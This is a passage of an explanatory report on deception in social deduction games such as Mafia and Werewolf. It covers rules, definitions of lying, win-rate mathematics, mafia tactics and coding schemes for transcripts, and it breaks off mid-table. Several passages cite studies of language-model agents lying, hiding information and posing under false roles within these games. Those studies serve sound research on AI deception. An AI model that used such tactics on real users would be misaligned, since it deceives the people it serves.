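# Deception and suspicion-shifting in social deduction games played in natural language

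## What is a social deduction game, and what counts as deception in one?

In a social deduction game, players with hidden roles try to work out who is on which side, mostly by talking. Usually, a few players know who their partners are and win by staying hidden. Everyone else starts out knowing only their own role and wins by identifying those players. The best-known example is Mafia, a party game that Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. Later games on the same pattern include Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower.

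In this report, "the deceiving side" means the informed minority, whatever a game calls them (mafia, werewolves, spies, impostors), and "the honest side" means the uninformed majority. These terms describe what each side needs in order to win, not how every player behaves, since honest-side players sometimes have good reason to lie.

These games appeal to researchers because they produce long conversations in which researchers know from the role cards who had a motive to deceive. Many newer studies use language models as players. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating this prediction. A language-model agent is a language model that receives a role, the rules and the transcript so far, and chooses what to say and how to vote.

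The exact boundaries of the genre are unsettled. West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, propose four conditions: there are at least two teams, the make-up of the teams is not common knowledge, somebody has an incentive to discover it, and players' actions in the game give signals about their team. These conditions exclude games such as Coup, where players bluff about their cards but each plays alone. In Mafia, a player has to persuade people that he was on their side all along, which West and Fendt regard as an entirely different task from persuading a rival in a game of alliances that cooperation is worthwhile.

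### The rules of Mafia

Most groups now play something close to the version that the game designer Andrew Plotkin described on his web page *A Mind Game*. Plotkin learned Mafia in 1997 and turned the gangsters into werewolves, so Werewolf and Mafia are the same game with different names. A moderator, who does not play, deals each player a secret role card. Two players are mafiosi and the rest are townspeople, one of whom has a special power.

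The game then alternates between night and day. At night everyone closes their eyes. The mafiosi open theirs, recognise each other and silently agree on a victim. In the morning the moderator announces the death, and the dead player turns over his card. The survivors discuss whom to remove for as long as they like. As soon as a majority votes for one player, that player is out and shows his card too, and night falls again. The town wins if it removes every mafioso. The mafia wins once it equals the town in number, because from then on the town cannot outvote it.

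Living players may say anything, whether "truth, misdirection, nonsense, or bareface lie", as Plotkin puts it. The dead must keep silent, and the moderator may not correct anybody, even on a matter of record. Plotkin recalls a werewolf who recited the history of the game so far but swapped the names of a night victim and a player the town had voted out. Those two players could best have objected, but they had to keep silent because they were dead.

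The special townsperson is the seer, called the detective in other versions. Each night the seer points at one player and learns from the moderator which side that player is on. This is the best information the town can get, but a seer who shares it will probably die that night, and a mafioso can also claim to be the seer and invent results. Other versions add a nurse or doctor, who can protect one player each night, and many other roles.

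Davidoff devised his version while teaching psychology to high-school students, when he wanted an activity that would fill a lot of time with little preparation. He told Plotkin in 2005 that he first had a couple of students secretly agree on a topic for the class to guess. Watching the discussion, he saw that the identity of those students made a better secret than the topic. He also wanted players to live with two kinds of error, convicting an innocent person and letting a guilty one go. His version had no seer or moderator, the town could remove several people in a day, and removed players did not reveal their roles. According to *Variants of Mafia Rules*, a collection of house rules, his mafiosi met only on the first night, and afterwards they killed someone only if all of them independently picked the same victim.

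Hiding the cards limits what the town can learn from a vote. Under Plotkin's rules, the town learns after each vote whether it was right, and can look back at who pushed for the removal. Under Davidoff's rules, the town had to end the day and see whether any killers remained.

### What other games supply besides talk

The later games differ mainly in how much evidence they put on the table for players to argue about.

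- **Werewolf** supplies the night deaths, the cards of the dead, the record of votes and whatever the seer has learned.
- **Avalon** has players vote on small teams for missions, which any spy on the team may secretly make fail. A failure proves that at least one spy was on the team, but a success clears nobody.
- **Secret Hitler** has the table elect two leaders, who pass a small hand of policy cards between them and enact one. Everyone sees the policy, but only the leaders know which cards they had to choose from.
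- **Among Us** is a video game in which crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors kill them. Players argue at meetings about where they saw one another and where the bodies lay.
- **Blood on the Clocktower** gives every player an ability, and many of these yield information. The storyteller who runs the game may feed false information to players who are "drunk" or "poisoned", and the dead go on talking.

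In Avalon, unusually, a player on the honest side also has to hide what he knows. Merlin knows who the spies are, but if the honest side completes its three missions, the spies can still win by correctly naming him, so he has to hint. West and Fendt contrast "I hate this pick" with "I'm not sure what I think about this pick". The second lets Merlin cast doubt on a team without showing how much he knows.

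### Falsehood, lie, misdirection and deception

In everyday speech we treat these four as the same thing, but in a game they soon occur separately. Suppose Boris is the mafioso, Clara is the seer, and Anna, David and Elena are ordinary townspeople.

After watching Elena closely, Anna announces that Elena is mafia. Her statement is a falsehood but not a lie, because she believes it. If Boris announces the same thing, he is lying, because he knows which side everyone is on. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives the barest definition, that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which also requires that the speaker address another person and intend that person to believe the statement.

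Neither definition requires the statement to be false. In the encyclopedia's example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade turns out to be there. Boris can make the same mistake because he does not know who the seer is. If he says Clara is the seer, believing she is not and hoping the real one will object, he has told a lie that happens to be true. Anyone who checked his statement against the role cards would mark it correct.

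A player can also deceive with a true statement. Boris might truthfully say, "David voted against Anna yesterday," but leave out that he himself did too. Philosophers call this paltering, which means saying something true in order to lead listeners to a false conclusion. Misdirection is a broader term for any statement that misleads without being demonstrably false, including remarks nobody can check, such as "something about David bothers me". Misdirection is enough for much of suspicion-shifting, which is any move that lowers suspicion of oneself or a partner by raising it against someone else.

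Deception is broader still, because it doesn't require a statement. A player can deceive with a question, a vote, a show of outrage or silence. On the traditional definition, deceiving people means causing them to hold a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but doesn't deceive anyone. Most of the philosophers the encyclopedia surveys would add that the deception must be intentional. So if the group removes Elena because of Anna's sincere mistake, Anna has misled the group without deceiving it. Research on games often uses the term more loosely. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing Among Us, lists falsifying a claim, hiding information and inviting a false belief as forms of deception, then measures their effect on the game's outcome. A study may report either attempted or successful deception,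 which are different quantities.

When Clara is asked for her role, she says that she is an ordinary townsperson. She believes this is false and wants everyone to accept it, so she is lying on any of these definitions, even though she does it for the benefit of the side she is lying to. A study that uses role labels counts everything a deceiving-side player says as deceptive and everything else as honest. It would therefore count Clara's lie as honest and any harmless truth from Boris, such as a reminder of who died in the night, as deceptive. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses Werewolf dialogue that language models wrote in Chinese, acknowledges that its own labels do not establish whether individual statements are true.

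Some philosophers would object that nobody lies in Mafia, since everyone agreed to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hugo Grotius, who held that one cannot lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths. Thomas Carson reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a liar must warrant, or in effect promise, the truth of what he says. On his account, two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their final price are not lying when they do so, because neither warrants the truth of what he says.

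The comparison with Mafia is imperfect. Each negotiator knows that the other's figure is false, whereas Mafia players know only that somebody at the table is lying. When five players say "I'm not mafia", four of them mean it and hope to be believed, and Boris's claim works because it sounds like theirs. Consent is a good reason to think that he wrongs nobody, but a weaker reason to say that he did not lie. For reading transcripts, the minimal definition is the most practical, because a researcher can infer much more from a player's role about what he knew than about what he intended.

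### What deflecting suspicion is worth

A mafioso's gain from talking can be measured against his chance of winning when votes are random. In a game with five players, one mafioso, no seer and a day phase first, he survives the first vote with probability 4/5. That night he kills a townsperson, leaving three players, and he survives the next day's vote with probability 2/3. He then kills the last townsperson that night and wins. His chance of winning is therefore 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 53%.

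If he talks well enough to halve his risk of being voted out each day, that risk falls from 1/5 to 1/10 on the first day and from 1/3 to 1/6 on the second, and his chance of winning becomes 9/10 × 5/6 = 75%. If he talks so badly that he doubles his risk, his chance of winning is 20%.

| Risk of being voted out | Survives first vote | Survives second vote | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the random rate | 3/5 | 1/3 | 20% |
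| Random | 4/5 | 2/3 | 53% |
| Half the random rate | 9/10 | 5/6 | 75% |

A lone deceiver loses if the town votes him out even once, so the benefit of reducing his risk at each vote compounds. With seven players, he has to survive three votes. His chance of surviving all three is 46% if the town votes at random, and 70% if he halves his risk each time.

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, argue that without a detective, voting at random is the best either side can do, provided that players' behaviour doesn't reveal their roles. The town cannot beat chance because the mafiosi can copy whatever the townspeople do. The town can also keep the mafia from doing better than chance by running a lottery. All players reveal a number at the same moment, so that no mafioso can go last and steer the total. They add up the numbers and divide by the number of players, and the remainder picks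 who is eliminated. The result is random as long as at least one player chose a number at random. The townspeople then vote for that player, and the mafia cannot stop them while the townspeople are the majority.

Migdał (2013), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, solves the resulting model exactly. Write w(n, m) for the chance that the mafia wins with n players, m of them mafiosi. Each day and night together remove two players, and with probability m/n one of them is a mafioso:

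w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1)

The mafia's chance of winning is 0 when no mafiosi remain and 1 when they are the majority. For a small mafia of m players in a large group of n, it is roughly m/√n, so a fair game needs a number of mafiosi proportional to √n. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the two sides had equal chances with about 0.64 × √n mafiosi, or six or seven among a hundred players. In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008), Erlin Yao pointed out that their main theorem fails under the conditions they stated, but he confirmed their conclusion with almost tight bounds.

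Small changes in the rules can change these win rates a lot. In Migdał's version, a coin toss decides the game when one mafioso faces one townsperson by day, which gives a lone mafioso among four players a 3/8 chance of winning. With five more townspeople, his chance rises to about 41%, because an odd number of players favours the mafia under this rule. Under Plotkin's rule, where the mafia wins once the two sides are equal in number, the same lone mafioso among four wins 3/4 of the time. A win rate is therefore weak evidence of skill at deception unless the number of players and the rule for ending the game are known.

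If the town has a single detective, the mafia needs a fixed fraction of the whole group, rather than just the square root of its size, to keep a comparable chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that the detective's most useful knowledge is of who is innocent. In their strategy, he checks players at random, secretly sends the cleared ones a list of each other's names, and asks the town to vote him out. His card is then revealed, which proves that the list is genuine. The cleared players now know they can trust one another, as the mafia members did from the start. A mafioso gains nothing by posing as the detective, because the town removes everyone who makes the claim.

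The basic model leaves out conversation. Its players never blush, contradict themselves, remember who voted for whom or have more influence than others. The 75% above is possible only because real players vote on what they have heard; a town that stuck to the lottery would hold the mafioso to 53%. Real towns talk because they expect to do better than chance, and whether they do depends on who is playing. In Migdał's experience, strangers usually remove more or less anybody, such as a person who is always nervous, while people who know each other very well can pick up on very faint signals.

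## Which tactics do players use to mislead the group?

A mafioso who wants to survive more often than under random voting has to give the other players a reason to vote for someone else. Most tactics for doing this are small, and many look like ordinary discussion.

### An invented day of play

In the invented example below, Boris is again the mafioso, Clara is the seer, and Anna, David and Elena are ordinary townspeople. The game starts during the day, so nobody has died and Clara has not yet checked anyone. Removing a player takes three of the five votes.

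| Line | Speaker | Words | What the line does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | "Boris has hardly said anything. I think he's mafia." | Accuses Boris sincerely, on thin evidence, and happens to be right |
| 2 | Elena | "I was thinking the same. I'd vote for Boris." | Joins the accusation without adding a reason |
| 3 | Boris | "I'm an ordinary townsperson." | Makes a false role claim, in the words an innocent player would use |
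| 4 | Boris | "It's the first day. Any vote now is a guess." | Pleads too little information, which is true of the other four but not of him |
| 5 | David | "Maybe, but we have to vote for somebody." | Rejects the plea and, without meaning to, invites another name |
| 6 | Boris | "Then look at Elena. Anna gave a reason. Elena just agreed." | Deflects by accusing a player he knows to be innocent |
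| 7 | Elena | "That's ridiculous! I only said what I thought." | Defends herself honestly, but sounds upset |
| 8 | Boris | "While you're all busy with me, nobody asks about her. That's what she wants." | Invents a motive for Elena |
| 9 | Clara | "I'm an ordinary townsperson too, but Elena does sound rattled." | Lies to hide her role from the mafia, then joins the accusation sincerely |
| 10 | David | "All right. I'm voting for Elena." | Gives Elena's opponents a majority, with Boris and Clara |

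Elena turns over her card, and the town learns that it was wrong. Line 3 is a plain lie, but both factual claims in line 6 are true: Anna gave a reason, and Elena just agreed.

### Accusing the innocent and inventing motives

A mafioso who accuses a townsperson usually takes something the target really did and makes it look sinister. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) noticed this when they read the transcripts of 44 text games between people, and *Putting the Con in Context* lists it as one of three mafia strategies. In their example, a player called Bianca says "sucks to be andrew" about a victim. A mafioso calls her flippant and then announces, "I'm going to vote bianca. she's so casual with life and death". The other players can see that Bianca made the remark, but they have no way to check whether it is evidence of her role.

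Another of the three strategies is to invent a motive for a killing. One mafioso wrote, "It might be Jonathan Kim... killing off Erin who accused him 'yesterday'". This is stronger than a complaint about somebody's manner because it seems to explain a death. The mafia can also manufacture this kind of evidence because they choose the night's victim. They can kill a player who has just accused an innocent person, so that the town suspects that person.

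A false accusation works best against someone the group already finds suspicious. *A General Guide to Mafia*, a handbook for games played on an internet forum, advises mafiosi to pick townspeople who look suspicious and concentrate on the weak points in their play. This is risky because if the target's card turns out to be innocent, the town can review who pushed for the vote. Many new mafiosi fear this and are reluctant to accuse anyone, which the handbook lists as a common sign of a mafioso.

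### Joining in and hitting back

A mafioso takes less risk by joining an accusation than by starting one. He adds a vote against an innocent player, and the townsperson who began the accusation gets most of the blame. *A General Guide to Mafia* also recommends provoking an aggressive townsperson, who will then make the accusations himself. Joining works only when the town already suspects an innocent player. A mafioso who always waits for a consensus becomes easier to spot, particularly if he joins a vote against a townsperson when the other candidate is his own partner. When both candidates are innocent, the votes reveal much less, because the mafia don't care which one is eliminated.

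Deflection is more urgent, since the mafioso is already under suspicion. In line 6 Boris attacks Elena rather than Anna, his first accuser. This fits the handbook's advice that players should not turn at once on whoever voted for them, because towns often remove people for overreacting. According to the handbook, the accused also does not have to convince his accuser, and usually only a few players are really pushing the vote. Boris needs two allies, and Clara and David are still undecided.

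Players can spot a deflection by the question it leaves unanswered. Anna said that Boris had hardly spoken, and by line 10 he still has not explained why. To notice this, the town would have to remember Anna's point while it argues about Elena.

### Pleading that it is too early to vote

The remaining strategy that Ibraheem and colleagues list is to claim that nobody knows enough to choose. Mafiosi in their games wrote "It's a little early to tell" and "It's a shot in the dark", although they knew everyone's role. This claim accuses no one, so no role revealed later can prove it wrong.

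If the rules let the town end a day without removing anyone, the mafia also gain from the delay itself. In the earlier five-player game without a seer, random voting gives the mafioso a 53% chance of winning. If he persuades the town to skip its first vote, his kill that night leaves four players. He then has to survive only one random vote, with probability 3/4, before his next kill brings the two sides level. This raises his chance of winning to 75%, the same as if he had halved his risk at both of the original votes.

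Players know that indecision helps the mafia, and they watch for people who avoid committing themselves. But the plea is often good advice. Forum games can have 20 or 30 players, so one missed vote hurts the town less than it does at a table of five. *A General Guide to Mafia* tells townspeople in such games to end a day without a removal rather than rush to remove someone the group has settled on without much thought. Any of the other four players could have said line 4 in good faith.

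### False roles and invented evidence

The simplest false role claim is "I'm an ordinary townsperson," which every mafioso makes eventually. A more ambitious player claims a special role and supplies results to support it. UncleSam's *The Art of Fake Claiming* explains how to do this in forum games where many players have special powers and a village leader collects everyone's claims.

UncleSam's first rule is to claim a role that one can seem to prove. A mafioso may say that he is a vigilante, a townsperson who kills at night, and cite one of his own team's killings as proof. If the mafia have their own investigator, he may pose as a town investigator and report real findings with some details removed. The other approach is to claim a power that is hard to test, such as a bulletproof vest, which only an investigation or a night attack can disprove. These claims become less believable with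 repeated use. So many mafiosi had claimed to be the rogue, a nearly untestable role, that UncleSam thought the claim itself had become suspicious.

Small details can expose a false role claim. The host sends each player a private message describing his role, and players compare these messages, so UncleSam tells mafiosi to copy the usual wording closely, including the host's grammatical mistakes. Timing can also raise suspicion, because a player with a minor role who waits until the third day to reveal it looks odd, while an investigator has good reason to be cautious.

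A werewolf can use a failed attack to make a false claim more believable. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024) describes a game of Werewolf in which one person played against language-model agents. As the last werewolf, he tried to kill the Sheriff, the player who decides who speaks first, but nobody died. He realised that the Guard must have protected the Sheriff, so the next day he claimed to be the Guard and said he had protected the Sheriff. His story fitted the facts because he had chosen the target himself. He kept up the pretence and won, but his success against 2024 models is weak evidence of how people would have treated the claim.

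The main risk of falsely claiming a role is that the real holder objects. If Boris, a mafia member, claims to be the seer on the first day, Clara, the real seer, can contradict him, and everyone then knows that one of them is lying. Even if the town votes Clara out, her card will prove that she was the seer. Boris kills someone that night, and the two surviving townspeople vote him out. The same lie is much more dangerous to the town when only three players remain, because a single wrong vote then ends the game. To remove the risk of contradiction, some hosts give the mafia a fake claim, which Rota and Dante's *Mafia Guide* calls a "safe claim".

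### Defending or sacrificing a partner

When the town suspects a mafioso, his partner has to decide how visibly to help him. The partner can attack the case or bring up another suspect. Either may save the accused, but if it fails, the accused's revealed card will make the defender look guilty too. Complete silence looks bad for the same reason. *A General Guide to Mafia* advises judging the case before speaking. A mafioso can criticize a weak accusation and later say, truthfully, that it was weak, but defending a partner against a strong one only links the two.

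A mafioso can also sacrifice a teammate, a tactic called bussing, from the phrase "to throw under the bus". He accuses his own partner and votes against him, hoping to get credit when the partner's role is revealed. According to MafiaScum Wiki's *Bussing*, he wants the town to reason that no mafioso would work so hard to remove his own partner.

Whether sacrificing a partner helps a mafioso depends on whether the partner could have survived. With seven players, including two mafiosi and no seer, and a day vote next, the mafia go on to win 87% of the time under random voting if the town removes a townsperson. If it removes a mafioso, the survivor wins 53% of the time. If the sacrifice earns the survivor enough trust to halve his risk at every later vote, his chance rises to 75%, which is still worse than the 87% the pair would have had if he had saved his partner. But if the partner was certain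 to be removed anyway, the sacrifice raises the survivor's chance from 53% to 75%. This fits the handbook's view that mafiosi should rarely use the tactic.

Experienced players know about bussing, so the trust is less automatic than it used to be. They become suspicious when a mafioso falls for trivial reasons, since one of the people who pushed those reasons may have been his partner. MafiaScum Wiki also describes two variations:

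- In a reverse bus, a mafioso who expects to go accuses his partner on the way out, so that the town will later take the partner for an innocent man whom the mafia wanted dead.
- In a double bus, two mafiosi who are both in danger attack each other, and the town may take the quarrel for one between two townspeople.

Voting records can help the town somewhat in identifying a mafioso's partners. According to *A General Guide to Mafia*, if the vote against him was close, his partners probably voted for the rival candidate to save him, but in a landslide they probably joined the majority. Even the suspicion of bussing can help the mafia, because a town can waste whole days on theories about who might have sacrificed whom.

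### Keeping quiet or talking more

A silent player makes no claims that anyone can later contradict. In slides on power and deception in groups, Giles, Metzger and colleagues call this kind of approach "flight", in which the deceiver stays behind the scenes and shifts the focus away from himself. The opposite is "fight", in which he defends his position aggressively or attacks. Flight suits a mafioso when the town is inactive or busy accusing its own members. It fails when someone asks why he has been so quiet, as Anna does in line 1. It also leaves him with no influence over a vote he needs to change.

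In the Berkeley experiments, Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues (2020) found that the mafia spoke more than the bystanders, even though the group tended to eliminate talkative players. In *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, they interpret this as a deliberate bid for the bystanders' votes, which the outnumbered mafia need. This is plausible, but their one-page abstract gives no counts, and the rules of the game could explain at least part of such a difference. Only bystanders die at night, so mafiosi tend to have more days in which to talk.

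In the 2022 collection, silence points towards innocence, but much less strongly than the raw counts suggest. Of the 72 players who never wrote a message, 69 were bystanders and three were mafiosi. But all 44 games began with a night, so a bystander should have died in each game before the first discussion. Excluding those 44 bystanders, about 25 of 290 stayed silent, or 9%, compared with 3% of the mafiosi.

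Ibraheem and colleagues report that the mafia won about twice as often as the bystanders in those games, but this does not show that the mafia's tactics worked either. In a ten-player game with two mafiosi that begins at night, the mafia would win about 70% of the time if everyone voted at random, slightly more than the reported rate of about two-thirds.

### How suspicion changes what a deceiver does

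The tactics above are partly replies to what other people say. David's reply in line 5 shows Boris that his plea for delay has failed, and in line 6 Boris tries something else. Interpersonal deception theory is an attempt to explain this kind of adjustment. *Interpersonal Deception Theory* (Buller and Burgoon, 1996) sets out the theory in 18 general propositions from which researchers can derive testable hypotheses.

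The theory treats deception as an exchange, whereas many earlier experiments had asked observers to judge statements from people they could not question. The speaker may say something false, leave something out or become vague, while trying to look natural. If the listener shows doubt, the speaker notices and adapts, and the listener reacts to the new behaviour. Throughout, the effort and anxiety of deceiving may produce signs the speaker does not control.

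Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1995), in *Interpersonal Deception*, tested the effects of suspicion in interviews between pairs of people, half of them friends and half strangers. Some interviewees lied and others told the truth, and the experimenters made some interviewers moderately or highly suspicious. Participants noticed both suspicion and deceit when these were present, and suspicion changed how the interviewees behaved. An accuser in Mafia can therefore read too much into a player's reaction, because the accusation itself may have caused it.

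Bella DePaulo and two colleagues objected that the theory describes deceptive exchanges without offering a central mechanism to explain them. The theory also deals mainly with conversations between two people, whereas Boris answers Anna in front of three others whose votes matter more to him than her opinion.

*Linguistic Behavior and Deceptive Strategies in Mafia Game in the Iranian Context*, published online in 2025, applies the theory to 70 experienced ("professional") Mafia players of similar age and social group. Players' roles correlated with how many verbs they used and with their use of the subjunctive (for what one wishes, doubts or supposes), the past continuous ("was watching") and negative commands ("don't vote yet"). These findings agree with the theory's premise that people use language differently when they deceive. However, they concern roles rather than individual lies, and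 the same pattern may not appear in other groups or languages.

The study also names four broader mafia strategies: shifting blame, avoiding leadership, using the serial position effect, and gaslighting. A player can avoid leadership while still talking a lot, by commenting on everything and letting others propose the votes. The serial position effect is the tendency to remember the first and last items in a series better than the middle ones, which would favour a mafioso who makes his main point at the start or end of a discussion. Gaslighting means making people doubt their own memory or judgement. Plotkin's werewolf, who swapped two dead players' names in his account of the game, came close to it.

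### Why innocent players make the same moves

Townspeople often accuse innocent players because they don't know who is innocent. They join accusations because someone else's argument convinced them, and on the first day they truthfully say that they have little to go on. Many fall silent out of boredom. Ibraheem and colleagues describe a game in which the player their classifier ranked as most likely to be mafia was a bystander who had kept mentioning and accusing other players.

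Players on the honest side also lie, as Clara does in line 9 to stay alive. In Avalon, Merlin has to hide his role, but *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) reports that the spies' side won 13 of 20 text games between people, nine of them by correctly naming Merlin. *CSP4SDG* (2025) separated lies from truths in those games and found that the honest side's lies came mostly from Merlin pretending to be Percival, another role on that side. It also found that a few bystanders in the 2022 Mafia games claimed to be mafia, apparently for fun.

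Emotion is no better as a guide. Elena sounds upset in line 7 because someone has accused her falsely. The psychologist Paul Ekman uses the term "Othello error" for mistaking a truthful person's fear of being disbelieved for a sign of lying. Deceivers can also exploit the opposite mistake, which is to take emotion as a sign of honesty. *Beyond Survival* (2025) includes a Werewolf case in which a werewolf is accused in a dying player's last words and says, with great feeling, that he will now side with somebody else. He is posing as a good player who has been wronged, and the pose is convincing because good players who feel wronged often do this.

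Even a move that mafiosi make more often than townspeople is weak evidence of guilt, because there are so many more townspeople. Suppose that on a given day 60% of mafiosi deflect an accusation and only 30% of townspeople do. In a group of ten with two mafiosi, an average of 1.2 mafiosi and 2.4 townspeople will deflect. A player who deflects is then mafia one time in three, compared with one in five for a player picked at random. If the town removes everyone who deflects, two out of three of the people it removes will be innocent.

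## How are accusations, defences and lies coded from a transcript?

The 60% and 30% in the last example are invented. To get real figures, somebody has to read the transcripts of many games and decide whether each remark was a deflection. Researchers call this coding. They write rules for sorting remarks into categories, so that two people working separately should sort them the same way.

A coder can record what a player was trying to do, whether they were telling the truth, or only which side they were on. The same remark can count as deceptive on one measure but not on another, so a figure for "the share of deceptive statements" means little without the coding rules.

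### Preparing the transcript and choosing the unit

Researchers first have to turn a spoken game into text and check it for mistakes before coding lies, because a missing "not" can turn a denial into a confession. *Transcribing Group interaction to identify lies* describes how Dunbar, Spizley and colleagues did this for 40 games between villagers and hidden spies, with an average of 7.6 players. Their speech-recognition software, Watson, turned "Those for voting for participant number three" into "those four what team for participants number three". The team then listened to each game again with the video, corrected the words and marked who was speaking.

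The next decision is how to divide the conversation into units. *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) codes utterances, short stretches of speech by one player that last about two seconds on average. Dunbar and colleagues coded speaking turns and rejoined those that the transcript had split. Typed games need no such division because each message is already a separate unit.

The choice between coding utterances and coding turns affects the results. In the invented day of play, Boris says "I'm an ordinary townsperson" (line 3) and then "It's the first day. Any vote now is a guess" (line 4), which are two utterances in one speaking turn. A coder who labels them separately and judges the second honest would call half of Boris's utterances here deceptive. If the coder instead labels the turn as a whole and lets the lie decide the label, the whole turn is deceptive.

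### Writing the categories

Lai and colleagues coded 26,647 utterances from 199 games, 151 from YouTube and 48 from Ego4D, a research video collection. Nearly all were One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles swap cards during the night, so a player can change sides without knowing it.

They used six categories, which they call persuasion strategies. In the table, alpha measures agreement between the coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

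| Category | What the speaker does | Ego4D utterances | Ego4D alpha | YouTube utterances | YouTube alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity declaration | States his own role | 293 | 0.90 | 1,066 | 0.87 |
| Accusation | Claims that someone has a specific identity or is behaving strategically | 669 | 0.74 | 2,830 | 0.67 |
| Interrogation | Asks about someone's identity or behaviour | 695 | 0.80 | 3,407 | 0.90 |
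| Call for action | Encourages people to do something, such as vote | 236 | 0.78 | 1,163 | 0.71 |
| Defence | Defends himself, someone else or an argument about the game | 570 | 0.62 | 2,696 | 0.80 |
| Evidence | Provides a fact or information about the game | 489 | 0.75 | 1,740 | 0.60 |

All other utterances, including questions about the rules, count as "no strategy". This label covers about half of the Ego4D utterances and 38% of those from YouTube, where the players were better at the game and talked about it more.

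The short definitions leave a lot to judgement, so the annotators' instructions also gave examples. "I'm not the werewolf" and "I think that you accused me of being a Werewolf very quickly" are both defences, but the second is also what this report calls a deflection, because it turns the suspicion back on the accuser instead of answering it. When Boris replies to suspicion by pointing at Elena, his reply would naturally be coded as an accusation. Deflections are therefore split between two categories that also contain direct answers and sincere suspicions, so Lai and colleagues' counts don't measure how often players deflect.

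A single utterance can do several things, so researchers also have to decide whether it may have more than one label. Lai and colleagues allowed this, coding "I'm a villager and she is the werewolf" as both an identity declaration and an accusation. Each category is then a separate yes-or-no question with its own alpha.

*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* assigns one of eight persuasion labels to each of 2,384 typed messages from 20 games: assertion, questioning, suggestion, agreement, logical deduction, compromise or concession, critique or opposition, and appeal or defence. Using one label per message makes counting easy, but the categories overlap. "I'm an ordinary townsperson" fits "assertion" because it is a definitive statement, "agreement" because that label's definition includes affirming one's own identity, and "appeal or defence"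 if the speaker is asking for trust.

The Avalon players chose these labels themselves after sending each message, and the other players could not see them. Players know better than any observer what they were trying to achieve. But labelling was optional, different players may have understood the categories differently, and nobody else can check a label that depends on a player's private thoughts.

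### Training coders and measuring agreement

When outside coders label a transcript, researchers can test whether the coding rules are clear enough by checking whether the coders agree. Lai and colleagues had three annotators code the same dialogues, measured their agreement, discussed the cases where they differed and wrote a general rule to settle them. They repeated this until alpha, the measure of agreement, exceeded 0.6 in every category. The annotators then coded the remaining games independently.

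The measure they used, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the coders' actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels the coders assigned will differ.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six of the ten, so their observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1, so the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement differ is (2 × 14 × 6)/(20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which means Meg and Owen agree hardly more than if they had assigned the same labels at random.

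Raw agreement is most misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 utterances and each marks five as containing a false role claim, but only one utterance is marked by both. Their raw agreement is 92%, because both left 91 utterances unmarked, even though they agree on only one of the nine that either of them marked.

| | False role claims | Mentions of another player |
|---|---|---|
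| Utterances each coder marks | 5 | 50 |
| Marked by both | 1 | 46 |
| Marked by neither | 91 | 46 |
| Marked by only one | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement | 9.5% | 50.3% |
| Alpha | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The coders disagree on eight utterances in each column, so their raw agreement is 92% in both. That is a good result for mentions of another player, but for false role claims the agreement comes almost entirely from the 91 utterances that obviously contain no such claim. If one coder marked five false claims and the other never used the category, they would still agree on 95% of the utterances, but alpha would be slightly below zero.

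Many of the most interesting moves are rare. Honest and false identity declarations together make up only about 5% of the utterances that Lai and colleagues coded.

### How reliable the strategy codes are

Alpha for evidence in the YouTube games was 0.60, which means that the annotators disagreed 40% as often as they would have by chance. If evidence was as common in the training dialogues as in the YouTube games overall (about 8% of utterances), a second annotator would confirm about 63% of the utterances that the first marked as evidence. The same calculation for the Ego4D games gives about 66% for defence and about 90% for identity declarations.

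People disagree about evidence because a remark can state facts about the game and also make an accusation, as when Boris says, "Anna gave a reason. Elena just agreed." Defence is also hard to code because a remark often counts as a defence only in light of what somebody said before it.

How high alpha needs to be depends on how researchers will use the data. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe 0.76 in one of their examples as "a modest degree of reliability". Half of the twelve alphas in the table of strategies are below 0.76. They are high enough to support the finding that players accuse one another far more often than they declare a role, but a small difference in how often two groups use evidence would be harder to trust.

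Hayes and Krippendorff also say that coders in a reliability test should work separately from the same instructions, on a random sample of the material or something close to one. The alphas that Lai and colleagues report come from the last round of training, and training stopped once they were high enough. Agreement may have been lower on the many games that the annotators coded afterwards without discussing difficult cases.

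### Deciding what counts as a lie

The strategy codes don't record whether a statement is true. If Boris, Clara and David each say "I'm an ordinary townsperson", all three statements count as identity declarations, though only David's is honest.

Dunbar and colleagues coded each turn as truth, lie or misdirection. In their scheme, a lie is demonstrably false, such as a spy's claim to be a villager. Misdirection might throw the villagers off without being factually incorrect. They then calculated each spy's rate of deception:

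(lies + misdirections) / speaking turns × 100

In one game, Player 8 spoke 179 times, with 12 lies and 37 misdirections, so the player's deception rate was (12 + 37)/179, or 27.4%. The average for spies was 16.49%, or about one turn in six. Misdirection was much more common than outright lying.

Spies on winning teams deceived more often than spies on losing teams, but they also talked more:

| Average per spy | Winning teams | Losing teams |
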